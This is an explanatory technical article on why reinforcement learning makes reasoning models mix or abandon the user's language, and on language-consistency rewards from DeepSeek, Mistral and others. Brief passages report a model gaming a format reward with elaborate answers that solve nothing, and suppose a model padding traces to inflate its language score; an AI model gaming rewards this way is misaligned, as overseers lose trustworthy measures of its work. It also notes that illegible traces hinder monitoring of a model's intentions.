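# Language-consistency rewards and other fixes for mixed-language reasoning

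## Why reinforcement learning produces mixed-language reasoning

Language models usually write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer problems in mathematics, programming or logic. Developers often train models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Under this training, the trace often stops following the user's language. It may switch between two languages within a paragraph, or turn entirely into English when the user wrote in Ukrainian. Developers have four main remedies: a reward for staying in the right language, fine-tuning on readable traces before reinforcement learning, a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, and a filter that discards bad traces before the model learns from them.

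The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text from web pages and e-books, without first showing it worked examples. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning traces were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. The team suspects the mixing came from the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages.

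*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a mixed-language trace. The question, in English, is how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The trace computes the least common multiple, 60, in English, switches to Chinese to find the multiples of 60 up to 100, and returns to English to give the answer, which is one. The mathematics is correct, but a reader who doesn't know Chinese can't follow the middle step.

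### How the training works

R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended only on the final answer. For mathematics problems, it was 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and for code, it came from running tests. The format reward went to responses that put their reasoning between a pair of tags. Neither part depended on the text between the tags. The team chose this design because it thought human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

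The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of responses, sixteen in R1-Zero's case, and each response i receives a reward rᵢ. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here std is the standard deviation. Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. This applies to the whole response, including its language.

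Suppose the question is in Ukrainian, and the model writes eight responses in English, of which six are right, and eight in Ukrainian, of which two are right. Leaving the format reward aside:

- The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1.
- The advantages of the English responses add up to 6 − 2 = +4, and those of the Ukrainian responses to 2 − 6 = −4.

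A correct answer reached in Ukrainian receives the same reward as one reached in English. English becomes more likely only because answers reached in English were correct more often. The next group will probably contain more English, and the shift reinforces itself if English remains more accurate. Training would favor Ukrainian in the same way if the model were better at mathematics in Ukrainian, or a mix of the two if mixed-language traces were correct most often.

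In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that accuracy-only training sets no upper limit on drift, which they measure as the statistical distance between human language and the model's output. The expected reward depends on the total probability of the right answer, summed over all the traces that might precede it, so the traces can change drastically without changing the reward. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates a fixed set of examples, does limit drift.

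The theorem covers what training permits, which may be far more than what happens in practice. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments on small models, two models that had to learn to solve the problems ended up with less legible traces under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning. A third model could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, and its traces were almost equally legible under both methods. Sullivan and Koller also doubt whether language mixing counts as drift in their sense, since bilingual people mix languages too.

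An accuracy reward treats languages equally only if the automatic checker does. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) examines checkers that require an exact match with the reference answer, and finds that their errors across languages are mostly correct answers marked wrong. If a checker makes this mistake more often in Ukrainian than in English, training favors English traces even when the Ukrainian reasoning is equally good.

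### Evidence from inside the groups

If the account above is right, mixed-language responses should outscore single-language ones within the same group, at least while mixing is spreading. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, checked this in checkpoints saved during the GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On English mathematics problems, a quarter of the responses mixed languages at the start, and these averaged 0.44 against 0.28 for the rest. The mixed share rose to 73% after 800 steps, when the averages were 0.68 for mixed responses and 0.44 for the rest, and reached 100% by step 1,800.

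This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, but it is weak. The samples look small, since every reported share is a multiple of 1/64. At step 1,200, single-language responses scored higher than mixed ones (0.61 against 0.56), yet mixing kept spreading, which the simple account does not predict.

Comparisons between finished models are even less clear. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, switched languages on 77% of Chinese problems, against 9% for an ordinary chat model of the same family. But R1-Zero switched on only 11% and its successor R1 on 27%, the reverse of what DeepSeek reported. Li and colleagues suggest that this discrepancy may arise because they generated text by always taking the most likely next token. They call their link between reinforcement learning and language mixing preliminary because these models differ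 in more than one stage of training.

### When the whole trace turns to English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports a series of controlled training runs under the name "cross-lingual collapse". The researchers translated GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school arithmetic problems, into five languages and trained three small models on the translations with GRPO and no language reward. They then measured the share of words in each trace that were in the question's language, using script to identify the language.

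The starkest result came from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on the Ukrainian problems. Before training, about 83% of the words in its traces were Ukrainian. Afterwards, 0.3% were, and nearly all the rest were English. Accuracy rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%. Both changes happened between roughly steps 100 and 250 of training.

In the other runs, the results depended heavily on the pairing of model and language. Each cell below gives the share of target-language words after training, followed in brackets by the accuracy gain in percentage points.

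| Language of the problems | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 94.1% (+7.4) | 92.9% (+1.3) | 0.3% (+34.3) |
| Japanese | 96.4% (+6.6) | 95.8% (+7.5) | 2.3% (+45.4) |
| Korean | 82.4% (+14.5) | 94.3% (+3.5) | 14.3% (+39.9) |
| Thai | 84.1% (+16.3) | 8.3% (+31.7) | 1.4% (+27.2) |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% (+17.1) | 99.3% (+4.9) | 0.3% (+37.8) |

OLMo, whose developers trained it mostly on English, switched to English in every language tested. Llama stopped reasoning in Ukrainian but continued in Thai, while Qwen did the opposite. Llama's accuracy rose almost as much in Thai as in Ukrainian, so a large gain in accuracy does not require a change of language. Model size does not determine the outcome either. After training, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoned in the prompt's language less than 1% of the time in both Chinese and Korean, while an 8-billion-parameter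 Llama stayed above 90% in both.

A single model is therefore a poor basis for general claims. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava et al., 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a much larger set of runs, on nine models and eleven languages. However, all of those runs included a reward for the language of reasoning, so they cannot show the effect of rewarding accuracy alone.

Harder problems can make a model switch languages even if it had seemed stable. After 2,000 steps on the Korean GSM8K, 94.0% of Qwen's words were still Korean. When the researchers added a more difficult problem set, the share after the same number of steps was 14.5%. On MATH500, a harder test, the Korean share fell from 86.5% to 2.1% while accuracy rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. This fits how the advantage is calculated. If a model's English is better than its Korean, the difference should show up in its score on hard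 problems.

Two further results support this reading. Training can only reinforce English reasoning if the model sometimes produces it. When Llama's sampling was changed to pick unlikely words less often, the traces stayed about 81% Ukrainian and accuracy reached only 65.6%, compared with 70.9% in the original run. In addition, before the larger OLMo model was trained on Chinese problems, it solved 36% of the test problems in English but not in Chinese. After training, that share fell to 10%, and the model also solved almost every problem from the English prompt that it solved from the Chinese one. It seems to have learned to apply its English ability to Chinese questions more than to reason better in Chinese.

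Mixed-language reasoning was a familiar hazard by August 2026. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes training a model to reason in Greek, lists it among the risks that its reinforcement learning had to allow for.

### Mixing and reversion are different faults

R1-Zero's traces showed language mixing, the use of two or more languages within one trace. Llama's Ukrainian run showed language reversion, in which the whole trace moves into the language that dominated the model's training, usually English. *x1* (2026), a study of models that choose which language to think in, similarly distinguishes sentence-level mixing from a complete switch of the thinking language.

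Some traces borrow only words or short labels from another language. In the collapse experiments, some Korean traces had English labels such as "Initial Investment" in front of Korean sentences. Li and colleagues found Chinese traces that used the English word "undefined", which is more precise than its Chinese counterparts and takes one token instead of two. Researchers disagree about whether such borrowing makes a model more accurate.

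A test for mixed languages can miss a model that reasons entirely in a language other than the prompt's. Wang and colleagues measured mixing by identifying the language of each line in a trace and computing the entropy of the result, which is zero when all the lines are in one language. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained to keep to one language, still scored 0.48 on French logic puzzles and 0.22 on Hindi ones, against 0.02 on English. On Japanese puzzles it scored 0.01, but a model could get that score by reasoning entirely in Japanese or entirely in English.

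A filter that rejects mixed-language traces has the same weakness, because it accepts a trace written entirely in English even when the question is in another language. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 may still reason, and even reply, in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese.

Which fault is worse depends on who is reading. DeepSeek cleaned up the traces mainly for users, who find mixed text hard to follow. People and programs also check a model's reasoning for signs of what it intends to do, and Sullivan and Koller warn that illegible traces make intentions harder to establish and actions harder to predict. A fluent English trace is useless to a Ukrainian user who reads no English, but it may suit an English-speaking safety team. Both can fail to follow a trace that changes language every few lines.

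### Where each remedy acts

The four training stages of DeepSeek-R1, the model that followed R1-Zero, show where the remedies act. The team first fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand readable traces. This cold-start fine-tuning changes the starting model, and therefore the mix of languages in the first groups of responses that GRPO compares.

The second step was reinforcement learning, this time with an added reward for the share of words in the target language. A correct answer that mixes in another language now receives a lower reward than one that doesn't.

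In the third stage, the team used rejection sampling: it generated many responses with the resulting model and discarded wrong answers and traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The team combined the remaining 600,000 or so reasoning examples with about 200,000 examples of other kinds for a new round of fine-tuning. That round started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the second stage could affect the final model's use of language only through the text the team had kept. A second round of reinforcement learning, again with the language reward, completed the model.

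The remaining remedy, the KL penalty, acts on the update itself. It penalizes the model for giving words different probabilities than a reference model does, which limits how far the advantages can move the model. R1-Zero was trained with the same KL coefficient as the first round of R1's reinforcement learning, and it still mixed languages.

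## DeepSeek-R1's reward for the share of target-language words

To keep R1's traces in one language, DeepSeek added a third term to the reward it had used for R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* defines this term as the fraction of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

language reward = target-language words in the trace / all words in the trace

The score ranges from 0, for a trace with no target-language words, to 1, for a trace wholly in the target language. It excludes the final answer, which comes after the trace. The team added the score to the rest of the reward without scaling it down, so on a mathematics problem a fully consistent trace added as much to the reward as a correct answer.

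On reasoning problems, DeepSeek added the language reward to the accuracy and format rewards. On general requests such as writing tasks, which it included only in the last 400 steps of R1's reinforcement learning, it added the language reward to the score of a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer. DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness graded only the final summary, so on the requests it scored, the language reward was the only part of the total reward that depended on the wording of the trace.

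### A worked group

Suppose the model writes four responses to a question, and three are correct. All four are in the right format, so the format reward doesn't affect the advantages and the table omits it. The last column gives the advantages under the accuracy reward alone.

| Answer | Target-language words | Reward | Advantage | Advantage on accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 1.60 | +0.39 | +0.58 |
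| Correct | 95% | 1.95 | +1.38 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | 100% | 1.00 | −1.31 | −1.73 |
| Correct | 30% | 1.30 | −0.46 | +0.58 |

The rewards average 1.4625, with a standard deviation of about 0.352. The wrong answer still has a large negative advantage despite its perfect language score. The advantage of the correct answer with 30% target-language words drops from +0.58 to −0.46, so training now makes a correct solution less likely because of its language.

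The correct response with 60% of its words in the target language keeps a positive advantage, so the update makes the whole response more likely, including the words in another language. The reward can still reduce mixing over time, because each response's reward is compared with the group's average. Once most correct responses have 95% of their words in the target language, a correct response with 60% will usually score below that average.

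A short formula shows when a correct answer ends up with a negative advantage. Let s be its share of target-language words, s̄ the group's average share, and p the fraction of the group's answers that are correct. The advantage is negative when

s̄ − s > 1 − p

In the example, p is 0.75 and s̄ is about 0.71, so correct answers with a share below about 46% become less likely. If fifteen of sixteen answers are correct, a correct answer becomes less likely when its share is more than about 6 points below average. If only one is correct, its share would have to be about 94 points below average, so training will almost always reinforce that answer whatever its language. The reward therefore does least to discourage correct English answers to hard questions, the kind that turned Qwen's Korean traces into English in the collapse experiments.

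Under the accuracy reward alone, a wrong answer never has a positive advantage. With the language reward added, it does when its share of target-language words exceeds the average by more than the fraction of answers that are correct (s − s̄ > p). If one answer in sixteen is correct, training reinforces any wrong answer whose share is more than about 6 percentage points above the average. On hard questions, much of the pressure toward the target language therefore comes from reinforcing wrong answers.

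### When language alone decides the update

If all the answers in a group are correct, the accuracy reward has no effect, since every response scores the same. With the language reward added, the responses can score differently, and language alone determines which ones become more likely. With the shares from the table and four correct answers, the rewards are 1.60, 1.95, 2.00 and 1.30, and the advantages are −0.40, +0.84, +1.01 and −1.45. If all four answers are wrong, every reward is lower by 1 and the advantages are the same.

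Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in these groups. If four correct responses have shares of 97%, 98%, 99% and 100%, their standard deviation is only about 0.011, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. In a group with equal language scores and half the answers wrong, a correct answer has an advantage of +1. A difference of three words in a hundred, perhaps a few names or technical terms, can therefore change the model as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

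This matters more as the model improves, because more groups then consist entirely of correct answers. In those groups, the update rewards smaller and smaller differences in the share of target-language words.

### How heavy the reward has to be

In the Ukrainian example from the previous section, six of the eight English responses were right, compared with two of the eight Ukrainian ones. This example shows when the reward is strong enough to prevent a switch to English.

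With the language reward, a correct English answer earns 1, a correct Ukrainian answer 2, a wrong English answer 0 and a wrong Ukrainian answer 1. The average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Each correct Ukrainian answer therefore has an advantage of +2, each wrong English answer has −2, and the rest have zero. The advantages now add up to −4 for English and +4 for Ukrainian, compared with +4 for English and −4 for Ukrainian under accuracy alone.

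If the language reward counted half as much, English and Ukrainian answers would both earn 0.75 on average, so neither would have an advantage. English answers would earn all of it from accuracy, while Ukrainian answers would earn 0.25 from accuracy and 0.5 from language. In general, the two languages earn the same reward when the weight equals the gap in accuracy between them. DeepSeek's weight of 1 is at least as large as any possible gap, so it should keep a model writing in the target language as long as the model sometimes writes in it.

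A trace that mixes in a few foreign words loses only a small part of the language-consistency reward. Li and colleagues found that mixed-language responses early in training scored 0.16 higher on average than single-language ones. If mixing itself caused that difference, a trace with less than 16% foreign words would still have a higher expected reward under DeepSeek's formula than a single-language trace. The language-consistency reward is therefore much better suited to stopping a complete switch to another language than to removing occasional foreign words that help the model reason.

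A smaller weight on the language term penalizes fewer correct answers. In the worked group, halving the term gives the correct response with 30% target-language words an advantage of +0.12, instead of −0.46 at full weight. Developers therefore have to choose a weight that exceeds the accuracy gap without discarding too many good solutions, and the gap varies by language and problem set. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* proposes replacing the fixed weight with one that rises when the target-language share begins to fall and decreases when the share recovers. The researchers have not tested this idea.

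### What counts as a word

Computing the reward requires identifying the target language and the words that belong to it. *DeepSeek-R1* does not explain how DeepSeek did either. The target was probably the language of the question, since the team used that rule when it cleaned up traces for cold-start fine-tuning.

The counting method can change the score considerably. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the Chinese share of a mixed trace depends on whether the program counts characters or groups them into words. Formulas and code also complicate the count. If variable names and programming keywords count as English, a Chinese trace gets a lower reward whenever it includes code.

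The collapse experiments used a simple, fully described method. The researchers deleted everything written in LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting mathematics. They then split the remaining text at spaces and punctuation, removed bare symbols, and assigned each remaining item to a language by its script, such as Hangul for Korean or Cyrillic for Ukrainian. Removing the LaTeX and symbols keeps formulas from lowering the score. But sorting by script cannot separate languages that share one, so a trace in Russian would count as Ukrainian.

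Whatever the method, the formula treats all words alike. A trace that is 95% English may contain scattered Chinese words, or it may switch to Chinese for the one passage in which the model finds the solution. The second trace is much harder for an English reader to check, but both score 0.95. The mathematics examples that DeepSeek later used to fine-tune R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a Chinese passage making up 5% of a trace that long would be roughly 300 tokens. In principle, a model could also raise its score without making the trace more readable, by padding it with target-language filler or by spelling English words in another script.

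### DeepSeek's own test

DeepSeek tested the reward by training a smaller model with and without it. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on examples prepared for R1, and which also began to mix languages under reinforcement learning. The supplement to the journal version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), shows the results over about 5,000 training steps:

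- Without the reward, language consistency declined gradually. With it, consistency stayed stable throughout.
- Accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition, was comparable in the two runs.
- Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was slightly lower with the reward.

DeepSeek accepted the drop in performance because people prefer traces they can read. It did not explain why only programming got worse. The counting problem described above may be the cause, since reasoning about code involves many English keywords and names, but DeepSeek published nothing that would confirm this.

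The test is good evidence that the reward increases the share of target-language words, at least for this model. It is weaker evidence about readability, because the plotted measure of consistency is the language reward itself. Neither human readers nor a separate language classifier graded the traces.

The language mixing that the reward had to correct was also mild. The plotted scores range from roughly 0.86 to 1.00, so even without the reward about six words in seven were in the target language. All the questions in DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning data were in Chinese or English, the two languages that dominated its base model's training. The test therefore shows how the reward limits mixing in languages that are common in a model's training data, but not whether it can stop a model from switching out of a less common one.

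*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* took a distilled Qwen model from the same series as DeepSeek-R1 and trained it further on Korean arithmetic problems, without a language reward. The Korean share of the model's traces fell steeply.

The language reward did not prevent R1 from reaching high accuracy. The finished model solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. This comparison is weak evidence of how much the reward lowered accuracy, since R1 also received two rounds of fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning.

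### Ukrainian and Korean runs with the reward

The collapse experiments provide the harder test. The researchers repeated the Ukrainian run in which Llama-3.2-3B had switched to English, this time with DeepSeek's word-share formula at half of DeepSeek's weight:

total reward = accuracy reward + 0.5 × target-language share

They also tried a threshold version, which adds a fixed bonus of 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian and the response has more than ten words outside its formulas. The length condition was meant to stop the model from collecting the bonus with very short responses. In another run, they left the reward unchanged and instead replaced any response in the group in which at least half the words were English with a newly generated one.

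The table compares these runs with two others from the same experiments. One is the earlier run in which a lower sampling temperature made unlikely words rarer, and the other mixed Ukrainian problems with Korean, Chinese and English ones.

| Llama-3.2-3B on Ukrainian GSM8K | Accuracy | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 82.9% | 16.0% |
| Accuracy reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
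| With word-share reward | 62.5% | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| With threshold reward | 62.1% | 85.0% | 11.9% |
| With filtering of English responses | 63.8% | 88.0% | 13.0% |
| With lower sampling temperature | 65.6% | 81.2% | 16.0% |
| With problems in four languages | 63.5% | 79.6% | 19.0% |

The word-share reward stopped the model from switching to English. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which a weight of 0.5 outweighs an accuracy gap of up to 50 percentage points. Before training, the model solved about 80% of the problems in English and 54% in Ukrainian, a gap of about 26 points. The comparison is approximate because these figures come from changing the language of the question, and changing the language of the trace may affect accuracy by a different amount.

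However, the reward did not increase the share of Ukrainian in the traces, which began at 82.9% and ended at 81.6%. Every additional Ukrainian word would have raised the score, but going from 82% to 100% would have added only 0.09 to the total. The researchers read their models' output and found that much of the remaining English in such traces consists of technical terms and labels like "Step 1". The threshold version gave no incentive to go beyond 50%, but its traces still ended at 85%. In this run, both versions seem to have worked by preserving the share of Ukrainian that the model started with.

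The word-share reward cut the accuracy gain from training by about half, from 17.1 points to 8.7. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* describes this as a modest drop in one place and as the loss of much of the gain in another. The second description fits the figures better.

The most likely cause of this loss is that the model reasons less well in Ukrainian than in English, rather than a side effect of the reward, such as making some correct answers less likely. In the other rows of the table, every method that kept the traces mostly in Ukrainian ended with an accuracy between 62% and 66%, including those that left the reward unchanged. If weaker Ukrainian reasoning is the cause, recovering the whole difference would require improving that reasoning, and a better-designed reward would not be enough.

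In the researchers' figures, lowering the sampling temperature gave almost the same share of Ukrainian as the language reward and an accuracy three points higher, although they write that the runs with altered sampling still trail the run with the reward. Differences this small between individual runs are a poor basis for ranking the methods, but they give no evidence that the reward keeps a model in its language with the smallest loss of accuracy.

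The Korean run is less informative. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Korean arithmetic with and without the word-share reward, then tested it on Korean general-knowledge questions from the Global MMLU-Lite benchmark. The reward raised the Korean share of the traces from 71.6% to 75.2% and lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 31.0%. Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so a half-point drop this close to chance means little. Qwen's traces had also stayed in Korean on the arithmetic problems without the reward, and the researchers did not test the reward on the harder problem set that had made its traces switch to English.

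### The reward in later DeepSeek models

DeepSeek kept a language consistency reward for at least one more generation of models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists it, alongside an outcome reward and a length penalty, for reasoning problems and for agent tasks, in which the model uses tools such as web search or a code interpreter. The report gives no formula or weight for it, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek still measured the share of target-language words. For general requests, the report mentions only a reward model that grades each response against criteria written for that prompt, whereas R1's training had included the language reward there too.

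The calculation of the advantage changed as well. V3.2's version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and no longer divides by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

where G is the number of responses in the group. In the worked group above, the advantages become +0.14, +0.49, −0.46 and −0.16. Their signs stay the same, and the correct response with 30% target-language words still becomes less likely. But in the group with shares from 97% to 100%, the advantages now range only from −0.015 to +0.015. Tiny differences in language no longer have the force of a right or wrong answer.

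When generating responses to train V3.2, DeepSeek used top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step. A foreign word that is very unlikely at a given point therefore never appears in a response, so training cannot reinforce it. DeepSeek applied the same exclusions when it updated the model, a technique it calls Keep Sampling Mask, and found that the combination preserved language consistency. It did not publish figures for this, but the finding agrees with the Ukrainian runs, in which top-p sampling also kept the traces about 80% Ukrainian.

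*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning in which V3.2 had used the language reward. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, using fine-tuning and then GRPO with rewards suited to each area. It then merged them into a single student model, which writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each next token.

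The V4 report mentions length penalties for the specialists but no language reward, and DeepSeek did not state whether it had dropped the term. If the specialists still received it, it would affect the student indirectly through distillation. The distillation loss is large when the student gives high probability to a token that has low probability under the relevant specialist, so it would discourage a sudden Chinese word in an English trace if the specialist rarely writes one. If the specialist does mix languages, the student would learn to do the same. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) again combines reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation.

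## Rewards based on language classifiers, for whole responses and for single steps

DeepSeek's reward counts words, but several later teams have used a language classifier, a program that predicts what language a text is written in. The reward depends on whether the predicted language matches the target language. Some teams classify the whole response, and one classifies each step separately.

### How a classifier labels a text

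Two free classifiers, fastText and langdetect, are common in this work. Both classify text by its spelling and ignore its meaning. langdetect stores how often short sequences of letters occur in each language and multiplies the probabilities of the sequences it finds in a text. fastText learns a list of numbers for each word and letter sequence, averages the lists over the text, and converts the average into a probability for each language. The label is the language with the highest probability.

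This probability measures confidence in the label, not the share of the text in that language. Suppose a text contains 60 Thai sequences and 40 English ones, each ten times more likely in its own language than in the other. Multiplying these likelihood ratios gives odds of 10⁶⁰ to 10⁴⁰, or 10²⁰ to 1, in favor of Thai, although 40% of the text is English. A label for a whole response can therefore detect a trace that has switched to English, but it is a poor test for English mixed into a Thai trace.

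Formulas and code distort the classifier's label, as they distort a word count. A Korean trace with many LaTeX commands, for example, could be labeled English. Developers therefore usually delete formulas and code before running the classifier, so nothing inside them affects the language reward.

### Magistral's small bonus

The French company Mistral wanted its first reasoning model to think in the user's language. According to *Magistral* (2025), the company's report on the model, early training runs without any language rule often produced responses that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral then translated 10% of its English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. It also added a bonus for responses in which fastText gave the problem, the trace and the answer the same label:

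reward = 0.1 for the right format + 0.9 for a correct answer + 0.1 for matching languages

A response in the wrong format earned 0, and very long responses lost up to 0.1. Because the classifier also identifies the problem's language, the developers don't have to specify the target language.

Mistral tested Magistral Medium on translations of AIME 2024. The model solved 73.6% of the problems in English, 69.3% in Spanish, 68.5% in French, 66.8% in German, 66.7% in Italian, 65.0% in Russian and 63.7% in Chinese. It always reasoned and answered in the language of the question. The differences from English are equivalent to between one and three problems on the test.

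Mistral suggests that the requirement to reason in the question's language may explain the lower scores, but it also notes that the model had a similar gap before reinforcement learning. The company did not publish a run without the bonus. Mistral also instructed the model to write its thoughts in the language of the task, so the bonus may not fully explain the model's consistency.

Such a small bonus could be enough, by the calculation in the previous section. When a correct answer is worth 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 outweighs accuracy gaps of up to 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11 percentage points. The gaps on AIME were smaller, at 4.3 to 9.9 points. They are only a rough guide, because they were measured between questions in different languages, while training compares English and French traces for the same question.

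### A Korean reward that was already near its ceiling

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Making Qwen3 Think in Korean with Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a variant of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B that reasoned in English even when the question was in Korean. They first fine-tuned it on Korean examples and then applied reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = accuracy + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × language + 0.2 × length penalty

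The accuracy, format and language scores are each 0 or 1. The length penalty is zero up to 8,192 tokens and increasingly negative beyond that. According to the paper, the language score is 0 if any unintended English appears. But the published code removes tags, code and formulas, classifies the remaining text as a whole, and returns 1 if the label is Korean. A mostly Korean response with a few English sentences would probably still get a language score of 1.

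Fine-tuning had already made the model's responses almost entirely Korean, and the language score stayed between about 0.98 and 1.0 throughout reinforcement learning. When all twelve responses in a group are in Korean, each receives the same 0.2, which GRPO cancels by subtracting the group's average. If one of the twelve is in English, the language term lowers its advantage by about 0.18 and raises the others' by less than 0.02. The reward therefore acted mainly as a safeguard against a return to English. The team did not train without it, so it is unknown whether the model needed this safeguard.

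The first training run failed for another reason. Its accuracy score collapsed to near zero after about 220 steps, and the team had seen the model write long, elaborately structured answers that satisfied the format rule without solving the problem. For the second run, the team added a larger language model to judge answers and overrule the automatic check when needed. The team told this judge to give a score of 0 to any response not entirely in Korean. A correct answer with English in its trace could therefore lose the accuracy reward as well as the language reward, a total of up to 1.2 instead of 0.2.

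With the judge, the average accuracy score on the Korean training problems rose from about 0.55 to 0.85. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 73.3% after fine-tuning to 83.3%, or three more problems out of thirty. Accuracy on a Korean general-knowledge test stayed at 60%. AIME and most of the other tests were in English, so their results are weak evidence of how well the model reasons in Korean.

### M-Thinker's penalty for the wrong language

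Magistral and the Korean model received a little extra for using the right language. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Natively*, made the right language a condition for earning anything. Their models, called M-Thinker, receive a language score of 0 if langdetect finds only the question's language in both the trace and the answer, and −1 otherwise. The full reward is:

- −1 if the language or the format is wrong
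- accuracy × (1 + agreement) in all other cases

Accuracy is 1 or 0. Agreement is a score from 0 to 1 given by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which compares the trace with a correct solution that the model being trained wrote for the English version of the same question. DeepSeek-V3 lists the key intermediate results in the English solution, such as equations and calculated values, and returns the fraction that also appear in the trace. A correct answer in the right language therefore earns between 1 and 2.

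A correct answer in English to a Korean question earns −1, which is less than the 0 for a wrong answer in Korean. No advantage in accuracy can make up for that. In the earlier Ukrainian example, six of eight English responses were right and two of eight Ukrainian ones. If the agreement score of the two correct Ukrainian responses is 0.7, the advantages are:

- −0.81 for every English response, including the six correct ones
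- +2.25 for each correct Ukrainian response
- +0.33 for each wrong Ukrainian response

Training thus reinforces wrong Ukrainian answers as long as the group contains many English responses. Once all responses are in Ukrainian, wrong answers score below the average again, and the reward trains only the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. For comparison, they also trained the same models with a reward for accuracy alone and with a soft reward, modeled on Magistral's, that gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language. The table gives the share of responses that langdetect classified as entirely in the question's language, with accuracy in brackets. Both are averages over the five languages after one round of training.

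| Model | Accuracy only | Soft 0.1 bonus | M-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.0% (50.0%) | 0.0% (46.8%) | 99.2% (35.6%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.0% (77.0%) | 74.5% (65.1%) | 99.7% (71.6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.0% (65.9%) | 76.0% (56.6%) | 99.2% (57.2%) |

The soft bonus had no effect on the smallest model's choice of language, as the 11-point limit predicts. When Zhang and colleagues trained that model with the strict language reward but no judge, its accuracy was 31.7%, about 18 points below what accuracy-only training achieved in English. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the soft bonus kept over 90% of responses in the right language in Japanese, French, Portuguese and Thai, but 0% in Korean. Two facts could each explain the failure in Korean. M-Thinker's accuracy fell furthest behind that of accuracy-only training in Korean, by 13 points.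 Korean was also the language the model used least before reinforcement learning, in only 0.6% of its responses to Korean questions.

The strict reward solved the language problem but substantially lowered accuracy, especially for the smallest model. A second round of training recovered part of the loss, bringing the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 42.7% and the 7-billion-parameter model to 63.7%. Zhang and colleagues point out that both models now solve more problems in the user's language than the original models solved in any language. Accuracy-only training still did better after a single round. The 4-billion-parameter model ended below its starting accuracy of 77.5%, possibly because its developers had already trained it thoroughly to think in English.

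Removing the judge from the smallest model's reward left language consistency at 99% but lowered accuracy by about four points. Removing the language term instead raised accuracy to 50.2%, but every response to a question in the five training languages then failed the language test. The judge's reward therefore improved the reasoning without affecting its language, even though it rewarded agreement with an English solution.

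Langdetect produced both the reward and the consistency figures, so Zhang and colleagues also had people examine 20 responses per language from each of two finished models. The reviewers found mixed languages in 7% of the larger model's responses and 29% of the smaller one's. In Thai, they found mixing in 55% of the smaller model's responses, although langdetect had passed 99.9% of its Thai responses on the full test. This is strong evidence that langdetect can miss mixing on a large scale, though Zhang and colleagues consider it robust enough to guide training.

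### Progressive Code-Switching

Labeling each step separately makes it harder for mixed-language text to pass a language check. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* introduces a reward of this kind, called PCS. When Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with M-Thinker's method, the whole-response check classified traces full of English and Chinese as Thai.

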